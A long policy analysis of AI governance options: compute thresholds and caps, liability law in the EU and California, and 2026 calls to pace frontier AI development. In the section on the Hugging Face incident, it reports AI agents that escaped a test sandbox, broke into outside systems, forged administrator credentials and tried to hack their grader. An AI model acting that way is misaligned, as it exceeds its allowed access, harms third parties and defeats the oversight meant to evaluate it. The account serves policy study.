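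A ceiling on training is only as good as the coalition's knowledge of where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose three kinds of work:

- Intelligence and police agencies find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
- The coalition tracks new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them.
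- Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach the limit on training. The limit on chips therefore enforces the limit on training even at sites that nobody inspects.

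The draft lists its own drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and some governments might abuse the powers involved. Scher and colleagues also think that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up.

### What efficiency does to a fixed number

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching a well-known 2012 image-recognition system took 44 times fewer operations by 2019, or about 1.7 times fewer each year. For language models, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the efficiency gain at threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, late 2025) put it at about sixfold.

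These studies used different tasks and methods, so the rising figures don't prove that progress sped up. The estimates are also rough. One method Ho and colleagues tried, which they called quite unreliable, gave reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

If the sixfold figure is right, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The table compares three rates.

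| Yearly gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 2 years |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation models would need less training compute than the EU's trigger in about 15 months. It would become legal under the draft agreement in about two and a half years, if the agreement only capped the size of training runs.

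Orrick notes that cheaper computing has the opposite effect, bringing more developers over a fixed compute threshold. Both can happen at once, so a law can cover a large, clumsy model but not a small, dangerous one.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers once may need only 10^24 with these methods. The extra computing happens after training, and none of the compute thresholds in Ansari's survey, including the EU's, imposes any duty based on it.

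### Kaplan's disclosure

Until December 2026 outsiders had to guess how much computing the leading models used, because developers kept the figures secret from their competitors. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in what models can do. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, so those models would fall below California's 10^26 threshold even though the state counts later training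 too.

A reporting trigger set too high is a serious problem, but lowering it is easy. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the 10^26 threshold had kept an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. McCandlish added that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so it expects the lower threshold to bring in more of its own models than of most other companies'.

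Anthropic's request for a lower trigger does not fit easily with the simplest account of capture, in which a company defends a threshold because its products fall below it. But a lower trigger would require Anthropic to report and test, whereas a ceiling at the same number would have prevented it from training some models. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the law's definitions. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the state's page *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

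Caps are harder to fix. A limit of 10^26 would have left Anthropic free to release most of its 2026 models. The draft agreement's limit is a hundred times lower and would have stopped any that exceeded it. But a secret project would now need fewer chips than people had assumed. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26. That is consistent with Kaplan's statement, which covered only "most" of the models.

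The disclosure did not show that computing power had stopped mattering, and Kaplan still described it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, 10^26 operations cost between $140 million and $210 million, or about 2% of that quarter's bill. Most of the money goes on serving customers and running experiments, so a rule about the size of a single training run does not cover most of what a developer does with its chips.

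### Lower ceilings, limits on research and control of chips

The draft agreement lets its members change the thresholds, so they could lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. To hold abilities steady against a sixfold yearly gain, they would have to cut the ceiling to a sixth each year. But the 16 chips that anyone may own unmonitored can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, and the ceiling would fall below that after about eleven months. People could then break the rule with chips they were allowed to own. The coalition would have to keep lowering the chip limit too, until it was inspecting very small businesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the more general point that a monitoring scheme has to either cover a great deal of computing at the start or keep expanding.

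Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the efficiency gains themselves. Their agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, much as governments already restrict work on nuclear and chemical weapons. This answers the objection better than a falling ceiling does, because the table's figures are based on research continuing at its present speed. It is also the most troubling part of the plan, because the authorities would have to police ideas as well as machines. An AI researcher can do some of this work with a whiteboard and a small computer.

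A milder version limits the chips that researchers use for experiments. Most improvements to algorithms come from trying many ideas and keeping the few that work, and the trials take computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If a company kept its human and AI staff but halved its research compute, progress would slow by about 27%. With only a tenth of the compute, progress would slow by about 65%. Other researchers might dispute the equation behind these figures, but Tadepalli's broader argument is sound as long as experiments remain a bottleneck.

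Companies and auditors could apply such a limit without a world treaty. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company disclose how it divides its computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that a cap apply to the share spent on making models more capable. The difficulty is in defining that share. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) expect companies to relabel their work to avoid the cap. They would rather the definition include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

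One advantage of controlling chips is that even efficient algorithms need hardware. Chip controls work best while dangerous abilities still require thousands of specialised chips, and every efficiency gain shortens that period. Delay therefore weakens this option more than it weakens licensing or liability. A government can pass a liability law as easily in 2030 as in 2026, but by 2030 it may no longer be able to find all the relevant chips.

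There is also a case for measuring something other than operations. Kaplan's paper discusses a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more computing does, so developers couldn't get around such a limit by becoming more efficient. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and coding. Developers could also cheat by making a model score worse than its abilities warrant. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z.

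### Why the codes have triggers and no ceilings

Caps on training compute had less official support than licensing when the first codes appeared. OpenAI had raised the idea of limiting the growth of computing power, and the open letter implied a limit at GPT-4, but Blumenthal and Hawley did not include one in their framework. Scher and colleagues published their draft after four of the six codes had come out. The pluralists' objection is therefore stronger for caps than for licensing, because few people in government had proposed caps and so no one needed to suppress them.

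It is harder to say who opposed a ceiling, because governments never proposed one for developers to fight. Developers' power may have kept the idea off the agenda, as Crenson described in Gary. Just as plausibly, officials briefly considered a ceiling and disliked it. Many of the published criticisms come from academics, who object that compute is a poor guide to danger, and this objection has become stronger since 2023. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

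Voluntary industry codes leave out caps on training compute largely because a cap low enough to matter would stop companies from making their next product, and no company signs a voluntary code that does that. Another reason is that caps are hard to verify. A company can't send inspectors into a rival's data centre, let alone a Chinese one, and it would be foolish to accept a cap without being able to check that others were keeping to it.

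But the difficulty of verification only partly excuses the lack of a cap, because only the search for secret projects needs intelligence agencies. The EU has inspectors, fines and a market that developers want to sell in, and its legislators could have barred models above a certain size from that market. They already had a threshold and a legal definition of how to apply it. Known companies could also agree among themselves to an audited cap, as Larsen and Dean suggest.

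The way the EU and California framed the problem helps explain why they adopted a trigger rather than a cap. Both treat a large training run as a sign that a model deserves a closer look. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about risks to inform later policy. If the problem is a lack of evidence, a reporting trigger is the right tool and a cap looks premature. That view suits developers, but many independent experts also hold it for good reasons. Nothing in the history of the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds shows that a company talked legislators out of a cap.

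Proposals for a ceiling returned in 2026 in different units, with Pachocki's limits applying to loss and Larsen and Dean's to a share of computing power. In November, California officials recommended that the state have the power to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

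## Liability: the withdrawn European directive and California's two bills

Liability doesn't require agreement on how to measure a danger beforehand, because a court steps in only after an injury. A ceiling on compute requires a number before training starts, and a licence requires a test before release. Liability also makes the developer pay for the harm, while a disclosure rule tells people about a danger but costs the developer little if the danger comes true.

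Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. If its developer would certainly have to pay, the danger costs it an average of $5 million a year, and spending up to that much to remove it makes sense. If victims can prove their case only one time in five, the expected cost drops to $1 million. If every victim wins but the developer has only $200 million and no insurance, the expected cost is $2 million, because the developer can't pay more than it has. Insurance may not close this gap for the worst accidents. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five developers.

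### One patient's case

In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an AI program to set drug doses. The program recommends ten times the correct dose for a patient, a nurse gives it, and the patient spends a month in hospital. She sues the program's developer.

Her claim would usually rest on fault, which means that she has to show the developer was careless. She must prove three things:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care, for example by never testing how the program handles decimal points.
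2. That failure led to the wrong dose.
3. The wrong dose injured her.

Her medical records prove the injury, but the rest of the evidence is in the developer's test logs, which she has never seen. Even with the logs, an expert may be unable to trace a neural network's answer to a missing test. The person who sues normally bears the burden of proof, so if the evidence is inconclusive, she loses even if the developer was careless.

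Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate her if she proved that a defect in the program injured her, even if the developer had been careful. A safe harbour, by contrast, protects a developer from certain claims if it has met some condition, such as holding a certificate.

Courts can't avoid the problem of testing altogether, because a judge has to decide what care was reasonable, or what counts as a defect in a program that sometimes gives wrong answers. But the judge considers an accident that has already happened, while a licensing official has to imagine every accident in advance. Developers, however, must guess what a court will later decide, and a nervous company may hold back a useful product.

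### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed to make cases like the patient's easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, it wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but the proposed AI Liability Directive would have changed the rules of evidence in two ways:

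- **Access to evidence.** A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had broken the relevant duty.
- **Presumption of causation.** Once a claimant had shown that the company broke a duty meant to prevent such harm, and that the AI's output had injured her, the court would presume that the breach had led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely. The company could try to prove otherwise. For AI outside the high-risk category, a claimant would get this help only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

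The patient could therefore have asked for the test logs. If they showed that the developer had skipped an accuracy check that the AI Act required, she would not have had to explain how the missing check produced the wrong dose.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called this a surprise and counted 37 withdrawn proposals. Some members of the European Parliament and some national governments tried to save the directive, but the Commission confirmed its formal withdrawal in July (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025).

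Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". The law firm Wiggin, which quotes him, says others saw the withdrawal as a pragmatic sign that the EU wanted less red tape and more investment. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules. Such general pressure is compatible with capture but wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test without evidence about this particular rule.

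American pressure is another possible cause. US vice-president JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris that same week. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. A work programme with 37 withdrawals also takes more than a few days to prepare, so the speech alone can hardly explain the decision.

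There was also a respectable argument that the directive was unnecessary, because the EU had just revised its general law on defective products to include software. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back*, a law firm's commentary, argues that this law and ordinary civil liability should be enough. Voss himself had worried about the overlap in July 2024, but thought enough gaps remained to justify going ahead. That month, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the Commission sent Parliament and the national governments a text updated to fit the finished AI Act. The Commission apparently agreed with Voss then, but it abandoned the directive seven months later.

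The withdrawal comes close to what Bachrach and Baratz called a non-decision. The Commission predicted disagreement before Parliament or the national governments had adopted a negotiating position. Members of Parliament's internal market committee voted to keep working on AI liability, but they couldn't revive the text because only the Commission can propose most EU laws. In this respect, the Commission resembles Romer and Rosenthal's single proposer far more closely than anyone in Washington does. However, it used its control of the agenda openly and gave a reason.

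### Access to the drafting of the EU code

The Commission withdrew the directive between the second and third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts chaired the groups that wrote the code, which had nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that participants had unequal access. They reported that companies that build models had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly had to submit questions through an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Critics also objected to changes in the drafts. For example, the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. If company lobbying caused that change,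 it would be an example of capture through text.

The AI Act gave developers a special role in drafting codes. Under Article 56, the EU's AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part in drawing up a code, while campaigners, academics and other companies "may support the process". This makes practical sense because developers have to follow the code and know what their tests can measure. But that knowledge also lets them tell the drafters that a demanding test is impossible, a claim outsiders can't easily check.

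Even with equal access, the code wouldn't have covered liability, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models concern documentation, copyright, security, risk assessment and incident reports. The Act gives injured people no right to damages, and a voluntary code can't create one. Legislators had already narrowed the options before the first workshop by putting safety duties in the AI Act and leaving compensation to the directive that the Commission later withdrew.

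The code could have gone further than the Act, because Article 56 requires the AI Office to aim for a code that covers "at least" the Act's duties. Signatories could have promised to carry insurance for harm to third parties. Still, signing the code doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. A judge might even treat the code as evidence of what a careful developer does, which would make a signatory that ignored it easier to sue.

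### The product law that applies to software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a general law adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who share free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt.

The directive imposes strict liability, so the patient would only have to show that the dosing program was defective and that the defect injured her. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume either or both, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely. If the program contains another company's AI model and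 that model caused the defect, she can also sue the model's developer. For physical injuries, she is better off than she would have been under the withdrawn proposal.

Other victims are worse off. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of job applicants whom AI discriminated against. The withdrawn directive would have made it easier for them to sue. The product law covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination alone. Companies also can't use it to recover their own losses.

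| | Ordinary fault law | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the claimant prove carelessness? | Yes | Yes, unless the company withholds evidence | No, but she must prove a defect |
| Must she explain how it led to the harmful output? | Yes | Often not, because the court may presume it | Less often, because the court may presume the defect or the causal link |
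| Can a court order the company to show its records? | Depends on the country | Yes, for high-risk AI | Yes, if the claim is plausible |
| Can a rejected job applicant claim? | Depends on the country | Yes, with easier proof | No |
| Can a company claim? | Yes | Yes | No |

Developers also keep a defence that, in most circumstances, lets them escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, since researchers still understand little of what happens inside large models. A developer might therefore argue that a defect in its model was impossible to discover. Courts may answer that unpredictability was itself a known defect, but until they do, developers' liability for such harm remains uncertain.

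### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed two AI bills written by State Senator Scott Wiener, a year apart. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included liability, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which did not include it.

Under SB 1047, developers of the largest models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or crimes by a largely unsupervised model. One overdose would have been far too small to count. If a developer failed to take reasonable care, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages, but injured people couldn't have sued under the bill. The bill didn't restrict ordinary lawsuits, though, and victims could have cited its standard of care in a negligence case.

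| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
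| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages, including punitive damages | None added |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | None |
| Published framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions and a yearly review |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
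| Penalties | For violations that cause or imminently threaten harm, up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, not including any damages, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

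The surviving provisions, chiefly the published framework and the incident reports, were already in the codes. Most leading developers had frameworks by then, so the legislature was largely requiring what they had already promised. The law did make those promises enforceable. A large developer that rewrites its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it can't lawfully make false statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer still writes the framework, so it can comply by setting itself an easy standard.

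Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was its scope, and had little to do with liability. The bill covered models according to their size and cost, so he argued that it might give the public false confidence while missing small models used in dangerous settings. Yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and covers even fewer companies in full. It drops the damages, audits and shutdown requirement, which may have been the real reason for the veto. But his stated objection could still be consistent with SB 53, because a crude threshold does less harm when crossing it brings only paperwork.

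Developers disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for less enforcement before any harm occurred and more reliance on liability after a catastrophe. Wiener accepted several of its requests, and the company then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic preferred liability to detailed safety rules, perhaps because liability would let it choose its own precautions.

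The opponents also included start-ups, academics and several Democratic members of Congress. Many feared that developers of open models would be held liable for what other people did with them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and the founder of an AI start-up, argued this publicly. After the veto, Newsom chose Li as one of the three leaders of an expert group, whose report in June 2025 emphasised transparency and evidence. Wiener based SB 53 partly on that report. One of SB 1047's best-known critics had therefore helped describe the problem that his second bill addressed, though Li's two co-leaders weren't known as opponents of SB 1047.

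A narrower law may have been the only one that could pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means 54 votes in the Assembly, where fewer than 50 members had voted for SB 1047. Congress was also considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the first half of 2025, and a harsher California law could have helped the ban's supporters. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the fallback was no frontier law, so anyone who wanted some regulation had reason to accept a weak bill. This explains why Wiener compromised, but not why the governor preferred disclosure to damages.

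California did legislate on liability elsewhere. In the autumn of 2025 Newsom also signed AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as the lawyer Zaharoff (2026) explains. The patient would still have to prove a defect or carelessness, and the developer could still dispute what caused her injury.

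### Certificates in exchange for protection

Some proposals would give developers protection from lawsuits if they accept more oversight. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out one version:

1. The government authorises and supervises several private bodies, which compete with one another.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them.
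3. The body checks whether the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands.
4. In return, victims can't hold the developer liable in tort, the general law of civil wrongs, when a customer misuses its model.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to write software that shuts down the patient's hospital. The patient could sue the criminal, if he were identified, but not the developer. She could still sue over the wrong dose, because nobody misused the program in that case. Ball's safe harbour also does not block consumer protection or civil rights claims.

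Ball thinks a central regulator would be too slow for technology that changes this quickly, and that competing private bodies could try different methods. A company can't watch everything its customers do, so it is somewhat fair to limit its liability for their crimes. Offering that protection in return for certification could also lead companies to take more precautions than the uncertain threat of lawsuits does. However, a certified developer owes no tort damages for a customer's misuse, so the public depends on the quality of the certifier's checks. The immaturity of the available tests, which made licensing difficult, would be just as much of a problem here. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, but those safeguards would have to work very well.

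Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed easier terms for immunity in June 2025. Under her RISE Act, a developer that published certain technical documents about its model would have been immune from many lawsuits over mistakes that professionals made while using it. A patient harmed by such a mistake could have sued her clinic but probably not the developer, unless it had been reckless.

### The lawsuits of 2026

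People can already sue AI companies under general law. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI for strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and a failure to warn, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought a different kind of case. It sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law for violating the state's anti-hacking statute. Duball calls this a class action, but *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST is representing itself alongside a law firm. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access and asks for no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks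 court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

LASST needed an injury of its own to sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST claims its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. LASST also relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, hasn't sued, and LASST's founder believes the reasons are structural. The case shows a weakness of liability as a safety policy, because a company pays for harm only if the victim is willing to claim, and a victim may have good commercial reasons not to.

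A public authority can sue when victims don't. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against a company's unsafe experiments. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI".

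Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as one violation, the total would be $1.75 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The injunction could cost OpenAI much more, because a court might order changes to how the company tests models. The incident apparently fell below SB 53's compute threshold, so the attorney general is relying on statutes that don't mention frontier models.

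### Why the option disappeared in both places

Liability had more official support than any other missing option. The European Commission had proposed it, and both houses of California's legislature had passed a version. Policymakers in both places therefore already knew about the option when California left it out of SB 53 and the Commission withdrew its proposal.

The opposition is much better documented in California than in Europe. Several leading developers publicly fought SB 1047, and OpenAI's warning about people leaving the state was phrased as a prediction but came close to a threat. Many of their allies had no stake in a frontier developer, and some of these had sound objections. In Europe, the industry is on record as wanting simpler rules in general, but it was the Commission that withdrew the directive, and the case for avoiding two overlapping laws was reasonable.

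The replacements also differ. Europe had already adopted a product law that covers the most serious physical injuries more generously than the withdrawn directive would have, so the outcome there looks like an ordinary compromise with gaps. California replaced a duty to prevent catastrophe with a duty to describe plans for preventing it. California's change fits capture through framing better, because it redefined the problem as a shortage of information rather than harm that someone should pay for. But independent experts also supported the new framing, and Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, had previously asked for more emphasis on liability.

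In both the EU and California, liability came back through general law within two years, so developers didn't gain lasting control over which options lawmakers considered. But its return is incomplete. California's courts haven't yet shown how much section 1714.46 will help an injured person. The European Commission has only reserved the right to propose another AI liability law, which rejected job applicants and hacked companies have the most reason to want.

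## Slowing down: the proposals developers made in 2026

The attack behind those lawsuits also led Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to call for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Pacing means slowing the improvement of models without halting it. No major developer had acted on the open letter of 2023, but this time the heads of several rival companies agreed within hours.

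### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, including ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses by itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report on the incident. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model, and the research model was mainly responsible.

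OpenAI also found evidence that its training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. In one run, the agents got steadily better at finding and exploiting weak points in the systems around them. In a separate test, another internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials.

OpenAI had already paused one model. A day before the disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company described how this unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run tests, and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Like the halts in the Seoul commitments, the pause was the company's own decision and placed no limit on anyone else.

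### Two reasons and three steps

Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. His claim has some outside support from METR, which published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

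His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei said similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. The attack did little economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People who doubt this forecast have less reason to accept the rest of his plan.

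The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and alone.
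2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, since rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

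Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought calls for a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about alignment from such weak models. He compared trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

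This is a fair point about technical research, but the signatories of the 2023 letter mainly wanted time to write shared safety protocols. Companies could have started that work with weaker models.

### The employees who asked first

Axios reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman and Elon Musk were among those who backed the essay, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as backers. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax.

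Others had made the proposal before Amodei. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By 5 August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested domestic rules that might pace that development. In *should we pace ai self improvement*, published on Noahpinion, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was discussing whether to restrict the use of AI to design better AI.

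People who called for "pacing" wanted very different things. Dean Ball, who designed the private certification scheme with a safe harbour, signed the employees' letter and had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate", according to a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Two months after Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. Executives can endorse an undefined slowdown quickly because it doesn't yet commit them to anything.

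### A bill in outline

On 30 November Amodei became more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asked for legislation on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk, as long as it follows a defined procedure.
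3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier company to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency can lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reach certain levels of capability, a company can't train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

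Suppose a company finishes a much better model every 120 days. Its researchers could normally use each new model immediately to design the next, but a 90-day wait would leave them using the older model for three quarters of the cycle, so each advance would take longer to contribute to the next. The rule depends on the words "significantly greater capabilities", because a company that makes many small improvements could argue that none of them was significant.

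The table compares the proposal with the options missing from the codes.

| Option | Amodei's position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Liability | Keep existing tort and product liability law. Compliance with AI rules gives a company no immunity. |
| Licensing | None of the five principles requires developers to hold a licence, though outside testers would need one. |
| Independent approval | Government can block training, internal use or release. |
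| Compute limit | None of the five principles sets one. |
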